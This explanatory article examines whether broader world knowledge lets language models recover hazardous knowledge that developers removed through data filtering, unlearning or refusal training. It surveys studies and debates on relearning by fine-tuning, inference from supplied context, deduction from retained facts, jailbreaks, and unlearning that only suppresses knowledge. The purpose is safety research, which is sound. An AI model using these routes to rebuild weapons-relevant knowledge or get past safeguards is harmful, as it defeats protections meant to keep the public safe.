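# Does broader world knowledge give AI models more indirect routes to hazardous capabilities?

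## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. What they learn is spread over billions of numbers called weights. Some of the text could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into a computer network. Developers try to keep that information out of their models, or remove it after training, while preserving the models' other knowledge.

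But "everything else" includes closely related science, so a model that has lost one narrow branch of biology still knows genetics, cell biology and laboratory technique. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of a high school chemistry course. Its contents are enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but removing all of high school chemistry would take out far too much. So the question is whether a model that knows more about everything else has more ways to recover what its developer removed, and whether those ways get easier as models grow.

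### Knowledge, capability and the tests that stand in for them

Hazardous knowledge consists of facts that would be useful to someone planning serious harm. Hazardous capability is the ability to help that person carry the harm out. It is easy to have the knowledge without the capability, just as someone can know the temperature at which sugar caramelises and still be unable to talk a nervous beginner through making a caramel sauce. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge as fairly localised in a model, while capabilities come from combining many pieces of knowledge, often across fields, and can come from pieces that are individually harmless. Capability also depends on who is asking. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user may already have a recipe from elsewhere and need only an explanation of the step they don't understand.

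Nobody can publish a full test of the dangerous material without revealing some of it, so researchers use proxies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built the one that much of the later research relies on. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three bands. The bottom band is knowledge every model should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. The top band is actual instructions for weapons. The questions come from the middle band, which covers knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms a component of it. Li and colleagues assume that a model without the knowledge in the middle band won't acquire the knowledge in the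 top one.

Guessing gives 25%, and papers tend to count a treated model that scores at that level as a success. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still takes roughly 25% as the ideal. Li and colleagues were more cautious, taking a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but not taking a high score to mean that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to reason from the facts to a working sequence of steps.

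Even a model that scores near chance may still know the answers. *Leak@k* (2025) reports a test that added a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose this option 12.4% of the time. It did so 94.2% of the time after treatment with one standard removal method and 62.5% after treatment with another. The usual test has no such option, so a model that now avoids all four letters is forced to pick one, and its answers look like guesses whether or not the knowledge is still in the weights.

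In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked treated models which pigment makes plants green. Two of the models answered "chlorophyll" when given the question alone, but produced gibberish when it followed a preface containing words such as "biosecurity". These models had retained the answer but stopped working when the prompt came close to the removed topic. A multiple-choice score can't distinguish that failure from lost knowledge.

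The multiple-choice format is also a problem, as Bogen and colleagues argue, because the model has only the question's wording to work with, whereas a real user can paste in a document, describe what went wrong and ask again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) add in *Deep Ignorance* that WMDP's biology questions test facts, and that real capability may also require skills such as interpreting images and operating software tools.

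25% is not obviously the right floor either. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless. The model in that study scored 58% before removal. If removal reduced it to guessing on the other 108 questions but left its accuracy on those 20 at 58%, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128, or about 30%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they dropped every question that other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868.

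### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

In data filtering, the developer searches the training text for documents on the unwanted topic and removes them before training. O'Brien and colleagues flagged suspect documents with a list of telltale terms and, in some versions, checked the flagged ones with a small classifier. The trained weights then contain nothing from the removed documents that could be recovered. But any filter misses some documents and discards some harmless ones, and a developer who finds such a mistake later has to train again. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

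Unlearning starts from the finished model and changes it so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer collects one set of texts to represent the forget domain, the knowledge that should go, and another to represent the retain domain, the knowledge that should stay. More training then pushes down a combined error,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

In RMU, the method Li and colleagues introduced, the first term shrinks as the model's internal activations on forget-domain text move towards a fixed random direction. The second stays small as long as its activations on retain-domain text don't move, and $\alpha$ sets how much retaining knowledge matters relative to forgetting it. On a model with 34 billion parameters (the individual weights), RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 75.3% to 30.7% and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge,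 by two points. But RMU alters only three of the model's layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure the knowledge more than it removes it. Making knowledge hard to express while it remains in the weights is called suppression.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but doesn't try to remove any knowledge. Li and colleagues describe it as the primary safeguard against misuse. Its weakness is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it learned to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering work, EleutherAI gives the main argument for removal, that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it never learned the dangerous material.

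Filtering, unlearning and refusal training are safeguards that are harder to maintain when someone else holds the model's weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text, and organisations routinely do it to adapt a model to their own work. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone can remove a safeguard by fine-tuning. The developer can't see this happen or recall the copies. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to undo a safeguard.

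### Four routes

If removal has worked, the model can't simply recall the topic. An indirect route is any other way of reaching it.

One indirect route is deduction from facts the model still has. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger but keeps cats and zebras. The model still has "cat", and it still has "big" and "striped" because the definition of a zebra uses them. These are supporting facts, meaning retained facts that together imply the removed one. A model that combines them regains the concept of a tiger without its name, though whether it will do so unprompted is a separate question.

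In relearning, by contrast, someone changes the unlearned model's weights by fine-tuning it, and the removed knowledge returns, sometimes even when the new text contains none of it. Researchers also do this deliberately, as a relearning test, to check whether unlearning actually removed the knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reasons that a model that never saw the removed facts shouldn't produce them after training on harmless text that doesn't contain them, so if an unlearned model does, it must have had them already.

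Inference and look-up happen at the time of use, with information from outside the weights. The user pastes in a document, or the model finds one with a search tool, or the prompt holds enough clues for the model to work out the missing piece. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning and write it as

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X}),$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the removed material. Given the right context, the unlearned model behaves much as the original did. For the tiger, a user need only mention that there is such a thing as a big striped cat. Filtering is no protection here either, since a model can read a passage about something it has never met before.

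Getting past refusals differs from the other cases because the developer never removed the knowledge, so the attacker only has to get the model to recall it. Strictly speaking, this isn't an indirect route to removed knowledge. It comes up in the same arguments because the result looks the same from outside, where a model with a safeguard gives a hazardous answer. But a successful jailbreak of a model that had only refusal training is not evidence about whether removal works.

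### Breadth, size and reasoning

People who worry that "more capable" models will find more of these routes may mean models with greater breadth, size or reasoning skill. Breadth is how much the model knows, across how many fields. Size is the number of parameters. Reasoning skill is how well the model combines what it knows or reads into something new. Their importance varies by route. Deduction needs breadth to supply the facts and reasoning to combine them. A model that knows relatively little but reasons well might deduce very little, yet still make excellent use of a document it is given.

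In practice, a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its reasoning ability tend to rise together. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr scored 58.1% on MMLU and 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions, while the 34-billion-parameter Yi scored 72.6% and 75.3%. Different developers trained the two models on different data, and these scores can't show whether Yi did better because it was larger, was trained on more text or reasoned better.

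Most experiments on whether removal holds up vary model size, because it is comparatively easy to train the same design on the same text at several scales. These experiments provide some evidence about breadth, since a bigger model usually retains more of what it reads. But a bigger model also tends to reason better and learn faster, and any of these differences could explain why removal turns out harder or easier at larger sizes. The evidence on breadth is therefore mostly indirect. A direct test would hold size and the amount of training fixed and change only how much of the surrounding subject the model had read. In the animal example, the test would compare two such models that have never read about tigers, only one of which has read about zebras and stripes, to see which gets closer to working out what a tiger is.

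### The model that never saw the data

Suppose an unlearned model scores 34% on four-option questions about the removed topic, where guessing would score 25%. Whether that counts as failure depends on what a model would score if it had never read about the topic. Call the original model's score $O$, the unlearned model's $U$, and the score of a model trained the same way but without the removed data $N$. Then $O - N$ is what the removed data contributed, and $U - N$ is what unlearning failed to remove. The gap between $N$ and 25% comes from the model's other knowledge and any test-taking tricks, and it is the quantity that matters for the question about breadth. Comparing $U$ with 25% mixes this gap with the effect of incomplete unlearning.

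This is why researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", and why *Rethinking Benign Relearning* defines successful unlearning as behaving like a model retrained without the forget data. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that no unlearning method can remove knowledge more completely than never training on it, so if a model never trained on the forget data can still reason about tigers, better unlearning won't prevent that reasoning.

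Few groups can afford to build such a model, but O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of one with 6.9 billion parameters. The versions have the same size, architecture and amount of training text, so any difference between them comes from what the text contained.

The comparison has its own weaknesses, because somebody has to decide which documents count as the removed data, and the remaining documents may contain the same information. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognisable one because the character appeared in people's personal photographs in its training data. WMDP has a similar gap between its questions and the texts provided with them for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) searched those texts for keywords from each correct answer and found a match for only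 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of those were coincidences of wording. A model trained without those texts could therefore have learned many of the answers elsewhere, so there is no reason to expect it to score 25%.

For a clean comparison, the retraining also has to start from scratch. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most left the supposedly forgotten information recoverable from the models' inner layers. Retraining without the data also left the information recoverable when it began from a model that had already had general pretraining, because that model already contained the useful features.

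## Three answers and the reasons given for them

Researchers and developers give three broad answers. The many-routes position is that a model with enough related knowledge can work out whatever its developer removes, and that this gets easier as models improve. The narrow-removal position is that careful filtering removes a hazardous topic but keeps the surrounding science, and that the model can't then work out what was removed. The access position is that safety depends less on what a model has stored than on what information it can get and what it will help with, because a capable model can look up what it doesn't know. Some people combine these positions, and at least one person has moved from one to another.

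### The many-routes position

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is appealing because nobody has to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model can't help. But when Anthropic filtered out very specific information about these weapons, the models' abilities in those fields changed relatively little, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing a very broad set of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful for science. Wei also expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. Wei's conclusion covered only these weapons and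 didn't rule out filtering for topics with few beneficial uses.

The many-routes position predicts small effects from narrow filtering, but a leaky filter would produce them too. Wei gave no figures, but an earlier report from the company did. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove weapons information from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and the models kept their useful capabilities. That is a real reduction, but about two-thirds of the above-chance accuracy remained. The 2025 report and Wei's statement may describe similar results in different tones.

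Bogen and colleagues explain why widening the filter is hard. A developer can delete a document from a training set, but has no comparable way to delete a pattern that the model has learned across thousands of documents. If a developer removes every document containing a certain phone number, the model can still learn the format of phone numbers from other documents and may produce that one anyway. A broader filter soon removes too much, such as high school chemistry in their example.

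The phone number example shows that removing data can't guarantee what a model will or won't produce, but not that removal has little effect. A model that happens to produce a phone number has no information about whose it is, and Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may make an unwanted output less likely. That reduction may be useful to a developer trying to reduce risk.

Barez and colleagues make a stronger claim about dual-use knowledge, which serves both good and bad ends. They argue that even after successful unlearning, a model may rebuild the lost capability from harmless knowledge it kept, or reach a similar result by a different route that the developer finds harder to detect. The less a capability depends on an identifiable set of documents, the less the developer can achieve by targeting documents. They conclude that unlearning is better suited to deleting specific data, such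 as one person's records, than to controlling what a model can do.

Their examples of rebuilding are hypothetical, however, and they concern unlearned models, which may never have lost the knowledge in the first place.

Developers could also avoid drawing such difficult boundaries by training models on a narrower range of data. At a parliamentary hearing with Britain's AI Security Institute in October 2026, Sarah Edwards MP asked why models meant for specific public-sector tasks had to learn from everything in the world. If the many-routes position is right, a much narrower model would have fewer supporting facts to combine. But it would also lose what makes general-purpose models valuable, a tradeoff Bogen and colleagues illustrate with a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can't do much besides make toast.

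The reasons so far support only the claim that indirect routes exist. To explain why they would multiply as models improve, a commenter in an online discussion of Wei's statement argued that better models generalise better, so they can infer more of the missing parts from what they do know, and filtering makes less of a difference. Another commenter pointed out that people worked out every existing dangerous technology once without having read about it, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle do so again. In an earlier discussion of *Deep Ignorance*, a reader had argued that the problem-solving skills that would let a model reconstruct hazardous knowledge also make it useful for everything else, so a developer couldn't remove that ability and keep the usefulness. The reader granted that language models had so far been bad at this sort of innovation, but that was in 2025, and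 it would be unwise to rely on it now.

One participant objected that the generalisation argument was plausible but that nobody had shown any evidence for it. Another replied that a good argument is itself evidence, since it should raise one's confidence in the conclusion. That's fair, but it's unclear by how much. The argument from human history, in particular, leaves out that the people who made those discoveries had laboratories and could test their ideas, often over many years, whereas a model reasoning from memory has no way to find out which of its guesses are wrong.

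A commenter in the discussion also said that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons information out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to keep the model below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, and that this hadn't clearly worked. Anthropic defines that threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The commenter's claim would be strong evidence if it held up.

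Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and how Anthropic tested it, supports only the last part of the claim. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for the training data, including deduplication and classification, but doesn't name weapons information as a target. The commenter may still be right, but we can't treat Claude Opus 4 as a case in which filtering failed without knowing what weapons information the filters removed, if any, or how an unfiltered version of the model would have scored.

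### The narrow-removal position

A researcher who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues, replied publicly to Wei in a personal capacity. The researcher welcomed the statement but thought people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. Wei hadn't said whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned terms or a multi-stage filter, or how much harmless related knowledge was lost along with the dangerous kind. It was also unclear whether the tests were textbook-style questions or longer tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

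Other readers were blunter. One noted that Wei's remarks about tools and the cost of broader filtering were predictions, and suspected that Anthropic had simply moved on to cheaper approaches. That reader also asked whether people now held filtering to a higher standard than other safeguards.

The author also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the documents it removed. The replacement can change the result a good deal, because even a document that should be removed usually teaches some ordinary biology. If the developer fills the gap with text on random subjects, the model reads less biology overall and does worse on harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filling the gap with extra general biology prevented most of that damage. The resulting models, of about 7 billion parameters, scored close to chance on WMDP without a notable loss on the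 biology questions in MMLU. The author took this to mean that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous capabilities. A developer who skipped the replacement step could see the heavy losses that Wei described and wrongly conclude that they were unavoidable.

If the many-routes position is right, this remedy may carry a risk. General biology is the harmless material closest to what the filter removed, so adding more of it should also give the model more supporting facts. The near-chance scores suggest that models of this size couldn't make much use of those facts, at least on multiple-choice questions. A larger model that reasons at length before answering might do better with them.

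Wei's main objection was the harm to science, and the author proposed a way around it. Perhaps only a small number of scientists need the dual-use knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could then train one model on filtered data and split it into two versions late in training. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, and registered biologists would get a version trained further on the removed material. This works only if a filtered model can learn the missing topic from enough text, and an attacker could use the same method to undo the filter in an open-weight model.

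Even so, the author's case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models. Anthropic can monitor Claude's inputs and outputs, so it can weigh filtering against other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues consider suppression after training even plausibly effective only when people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors, so on their view open-weight developers don't have that choice. Wei could be right about Claude, but that wouldn't settle whether open-weight developers should filter their training data.

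The two sides were also applying different tests. Wei wanted to know whether filtering could make some of the world's most capable models truly unhelpful, even with tools. The other side's evidence was that much smaller models had failed to answer exam questions. Both sides could be correct, and the obvious way to connect their results is to repeat the filtering experiment on models of increasing size.

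When the author replied to Wei, a shortage of computing power was holding up such a study. One commenter estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) costs about $20,000. The cost rises in proportion to both numbers, so training a model ten times the size on ten times the text would cost about $2 million. Large companies can easily afford that, but most academic groups can't. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly neglected filtering despite promising early results, and the cost may be part of the reason.

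### The access position

One reader explained what they took to be Wei's point about tools with the case of a perfect filter. The filter leaves the model knowing nothing about the hazardous topic but otherwise unaffected, it works at any model size, and no prompting or fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. The model can still search the web, run software and reason about what it finds, so it can get the knowledge in a few steps. To prevent that, the developer has to train the model not to take those steps or monitor it during use. But a developer whose training or monitoring is good enough to do this wouldn't need the filter.

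Sometimes a model can infer the answer without anyone looking it up. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that a developer has retrained without one patient's data but with data from many similar people. When a user enters some public details about the patient, such as an address, the model infers the patient's state of health by combining those details with a general pattern it has learned. The health information was in neither the prompt nor the retraining data, so handling that patient's records more carefully would not have prevented the inference.

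If developers can't close off access, they have to rely on the model and the system around it to withhold help. Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers, separate models trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, to check Claude's inputs and outputs and block hazardous material. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the classifiers are meant to stop extended help with building a weapon. They aren't designed to block single facts that anyone can look up. Wei preferred the classifiers to filtering, partly because Anthropic can update them when someone discovers a new jailbreak.

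A safeguard of this sort needs some of the knowledge that a filter would remove. Bogen and colleagues note that a system can't block pictures of Spiderman unless some part of it recognises Spiderman. Barez and colleagues see a similar problem within the model, which may fail to spot and avoid security flaws if it has lost its detailed knowledge of them. A developer can get round the first problem by keeping the knowledge in a separate classifier, but the second is harder to solve because the model itself needs the knowledge.

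Anthropic's testing also reflects the importance of access. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 search and research tools for the knowledge tests and designed its automated tests around realistic, multi-step tasks. It also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed and its research tools available, scored 63%. Those who used the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and every participant in the trial made critical errors.

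All three groups could look things up, so access to documents clearly wasn't enough by itself. A capable model made a large difference to what people did with that access. But the trial can't show how much of Claude Opus 4's advantage came from knowledge in its weights and how much from being better at finding and using information. On some of Anthropic's other biology tasks, which were meant to test long chains of reasoning, models could score very highly by finding the answer in the literature or remembering it from training. Stored knowledge and look-up were interchangeable in those cases, which supports the access position but also makes it hard to test.

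The argument from the perfect filter also has a gap, because it assumes that monitoring is good enough to work alone. If monitoring sometimes fails, the model's lack of knowledge is a second obstacle, since an attacker who gets past the monitor still has to find the material and get the model to use it properly. The argument also doesn't apply to open-weight developers, who can't monitor how their models are used.

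In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues answered the point about search tools by arguing that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use that tool without the model, so the model adds little. In autumn 2026 one of them withdrew this argument. The author already knew how to code but still got tremendous help from a fleet of Claude agents that ran experiments day and night, and reasoned that a model could likewise greatly help someone who already has all the relevant documents. The author now worries that the study was too optimistic about filtering, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. In this author's view, the robust solution for open-weight models would be to make them unable to learn or reason about hazardous material even when someone supplies it, which would require new science. This is a concession to the access position, but it leaves open whether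 a filtered model can rebuild the knowledge without outside help, which is the question on which the many-routes and narrow-removal positions disagree.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to six points on which there is at least some evidence:

1. **Deduction from retained facts.** The many-routes position needs removed facts to follow from the facts that remain, and to do so more often as a model knows more. If most hazardous details are arbitrary particulars that nothing else implies, breadth matters much less.
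2. **Shared internal structure.** Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share the same internal structure in a model. If hazardous and ordinary biology are heavily entangled, a developer can't remove one cleanly without damaging the other. The narrow-removal position needs them to be separable.
3. **The return of unlearned knowledge.** Unlearned knowledge often comes back after a little further training. The model may have rebuilt it from what was left, as the many-routes position would have it, or unlearning may only have suppressed it. Suppression would be a mark against unlearning but not against filtering.
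4. **Filtering and model size.** If better generalisation fills the gaps, a filter should do less as models grow. The narrow-removal position expects a good filter to keep working, or even to put a larger model further behind its unfiltered twin.
5. **Inference and look-up.** The access position predicts that a model with the right documents or clues will perform much as if it had never lost the knowledge. How much it can work out from weaker hints matters to the many-routes position too.
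6. **Jailbreaks.** If safety depends mainly on a model's willingness to help, it matters a great deal whether more capable models are easier to talk out of refusing. The access position is in trouble if they are, unless external safeguards such as classifiers improve at least as quickly.

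## Can removed facts be deduced from the facts that remain?

Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example shows how a removed fact could follow from the facts a model kept, but an invented example can't show how often this happens. Several groups have tried to measure it since 2024, and most of them begin by representing what a model knows as a graph.

### Drawing a model's knowledge as a graph

A knowledge graph has a point for each entity, such as a person, building or country, and a labelled arrow for each relation between two entities. The fact that Paris is the capital of France becomes an arrow from Paris to France, which researchers write as the triple (Paris, capital of, France). Several arrows end to end make a path. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that Paris hosts the Élysée Palace and that the Élysée is the seat of France's government. A model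 that had lost the triple about the capital would therefore still have a two-step path from Paris to France. (The lead author is Rongzhe Wei, not Anthropic's Jerry Wei.)

Nobody can read such a graph directly out of a model's weights, so researchers propose possible links and ask the model about each one. Wei and colleagues took their candidates from a public knowledge graph and turned each into a question with the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". When they asked the model to state its confidence as a number, the numbers were inaccurate. They used the probabilities it gave to the three answers instead, rescaled to match how often it was actually right, and condensed them into one measure of uncertainty, the entropy

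$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and about 1.58 when the three answers are equally likely. A link counted as part of the model's knowledge if "Yes" was the model's top answer and the entropy was at most 1, the value for an even split between "Yes" and one other answer.

The resulting map misses any knowledge in the model that the public graph doesn't suggest, and it may wrongly include links that the model would accept when asked but never generate unprompted.

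### Superficial and deep unlearning

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) avoided relying on an incomplete map of how facts are connected by teaching the models a small invented world. It has 100 people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts, and 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others.

In their main example, the developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model also knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. One of the rules is

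$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y),$$

so anyone who gets those two supporting facts out of the model can deduce the third. (The rule ignores stepchildren, which would matter in a real family.)

Call the model's facts $K$, the rules $R$ and the target fact $k$. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is everything in $K$ plus everything that repeated use of the rules can add to it. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts $U$, then $K \setminus U$ is what remains. Unlearning is superficial if the model has lost $k$ but the rules bring it back from what remains. It is deep if they can't:

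$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

Wiping the whole model would pass this test, so Wu and colleagues also define minimal deep unlearning, in which removing only some of the facts in $U$ would not have been enough. If the model contained only the three facts about the Ross family, there would be two minimal sets, each made up of the target and either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father. In the full dataset, a search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts, and deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

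Two measures follow from these definitions. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set $U^*$ gives it the best score:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. In the Ross example, a method that removes only the target has a recall of one half, and one that also removes the fact about Camila's husband has a recall of 1. If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced with the rules, so a method with a recall of 0.8 is better understood as having narrowly failed than as being 80% safe.

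Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on 55 family facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent reverses training to make the model less likely to produce the target fact. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is similar but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to overlearn the target fact, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. The fourth method is not in the table because it did so badly. The figures are the average accuracy that remained once recall had reached 0.8.

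| Model | Parameters | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-7b | 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama3-8b | 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, removing one fact meant losing about 160 of the roughly 700 facts, and the unlearning was still not quite deep. Superficial unlearning lost far fewer facts, and gradient ascent achieved it with little loss of accuracy. Most of the damage was to related facts. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two Llama models, they retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

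The task was hard because Wu and colleagues gave the unlearning methods only the target fact, without identifying the facts that supported it, so any supporting fact that disappeared did so as a side effect. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary unlearning leaves supporting facts in place unless it does a lot of damage. A developer who knew which facts to remove might do better.

The study also does not show whether the model itself could make the deduction, because it used rules to do so and counted a target as recoverable whenever the rules could reach it. Earlier research described in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models often fail questions that require two facts even when they can answer a separate question about each. In some of those studies, the model correctly retrieved the entity connecting the two facts, but its later layers often did not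 use it. A user can get around this by asking for the two facts separately and combining them, but has to know which facts to ask for. That is easier for a family tree than for an unfamiliar technical subject.

### Weaker clues about real places

Real facts rarely come with strict rules, so Wei and colleagues used a language model as a judge instead. From a public graph of more than a million triples, they chose 200 facts that each of two models had already learned. They applied five unlearning methods, in several configurations, to the models, which were versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They then collected every link the model retained on paths of up to three steps between the two entities in the target fact. They gave these links to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and told it to use nothing else when rating, from 0 to 5, how well the links supported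 the target fact.

One target was the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a complex in Toronto. These are the model's entropies for the target and two supporting links:

| Link | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| B+H Architects created Brookfield Place | 0.252 | 1.127 |
| B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties | 0.134 | 0.512 |
| Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place | 0.110 | 0.441 |

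The target's entropy is now above the cutoff of 1, so by the usual test the model has forgotten it. The model is less certain of the supporting links than before, but their entropy is still well below the cutoff. An entropy of 0.512 means a probability of about 89% for "Yes", if the rest goes to one other answer. The judge could still infer from these links who created Brookfield Place.

This inference is much looser than the one about Camila's child. An architecture firm known for its connection with a property company didn't necessarily design every building the company owns. The judge made a good guess, which is still useful to someone who can check it, but a model's knowledge could support far more guesses than deductions.

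Effectiveness here is the average proportional fall in the judge's rating after unlearning, so a score of 1 means the target has become impossible to infer. In most configurations the score was at least 20% lower when the judge had the supporting links than when it had only the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of the largest percentage drops come from methods that barely worked to begin with, such as one configuration whose score fell 94%, from 0.181 to 0.010.

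The results are more informative where unlearning worked fairly well and the model gave the same answers as before on at least 80% of nearby facts. Among these cases, the score for the most effective fell from 0.690 to 0.585 on Llama and from 0.702 to 0.534 on Qwen. So some of what the methods had removed could still be recovered from supporting facts, though most of the unlearning effect remained.

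The Llama result also gives some support to the narrow-removal position. That model kept only about 6% of its original supporting links, yet 94% of its answers about other nearby facts stayed the same. This is only one configuration out of 40, but it shows that a model can lose most of the support for a fact without losing everything around it.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge's ratings against those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. The students sometimes missed paths when they had 50 to 100 links to look through, while the judge sometimes missed inferences that took several steps. An attacker with a better reasoning model could presumably deduce more from the same links, even if the unlearned model stayed the same.

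### Questions that depend on the removed fact

Some benchmarks work in the other direction, asking questions whose answers depend on the removed fact. A correct answer suggests that the model still has the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Louis Joseph, a citizen of France. If a model has forgotten his citizenship, it should struggle to name the continent where he was a citizen.

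In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue that forgetting should extend to questions that rephrase the original, replace its subject, reverse its relation or need one step of reasoning. They call what such questions reveal implicit knowledge. If the fact is that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, the reversed question is which country has Ottawa as its capital. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite the version of the earlier paper published at the ACL conference in 2026 as evidence that erased facts can persist through paraphrases and logical associations.

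In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a benchmark of 1,614 such questions from public knowledge graphs, on subjects such as films, geography and people's lives. They used only direct questions to train the models to forget, then tested them on the other kinds. Their forgetting score is 1 minus the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the correct one. After NPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on questions that needed several steps and 0.209 on reversed ones. The original model had scored close to 0.1 on all three. NPO therefore made the model much worse at answering direct questions, but left it fairly able to give the same facts when asked in other ways.

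But the leak didn't occur in every case. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, NPO scored 0.992 on direct questions and 0.998 on multi-step ones. That model had already scored 0.582 on the multi-step questions before any unlearning, however, so there was less to remove. A new method by Dahal and colleagues scored 1.000 on both types of question with Llama, and the model's score on unrelated facts about the same entities fell only slightly, from 0.728 to 0.698.

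The new method trains against the target fact while preserving ten neighbouring facts. Some of those neighbours could be the kind of supporting facts that Wu and colleagues worry about. A perfect score on questions that depend on the target wouldn't show whether they are, because those questions don't test whether someone could deduce the target from its neighbours.

*GONE* also reports that general knowledge, such as what an object is for, was harder to remove than specific facts about people and places. Dahal and colleagues suggest that models hold common sense more deeply in their weights. If the same is true of basic science, the general principles behind a hazardous topic will be harder to remove than its details. That would support the many-routes position only if the details can be deduced from the principles.

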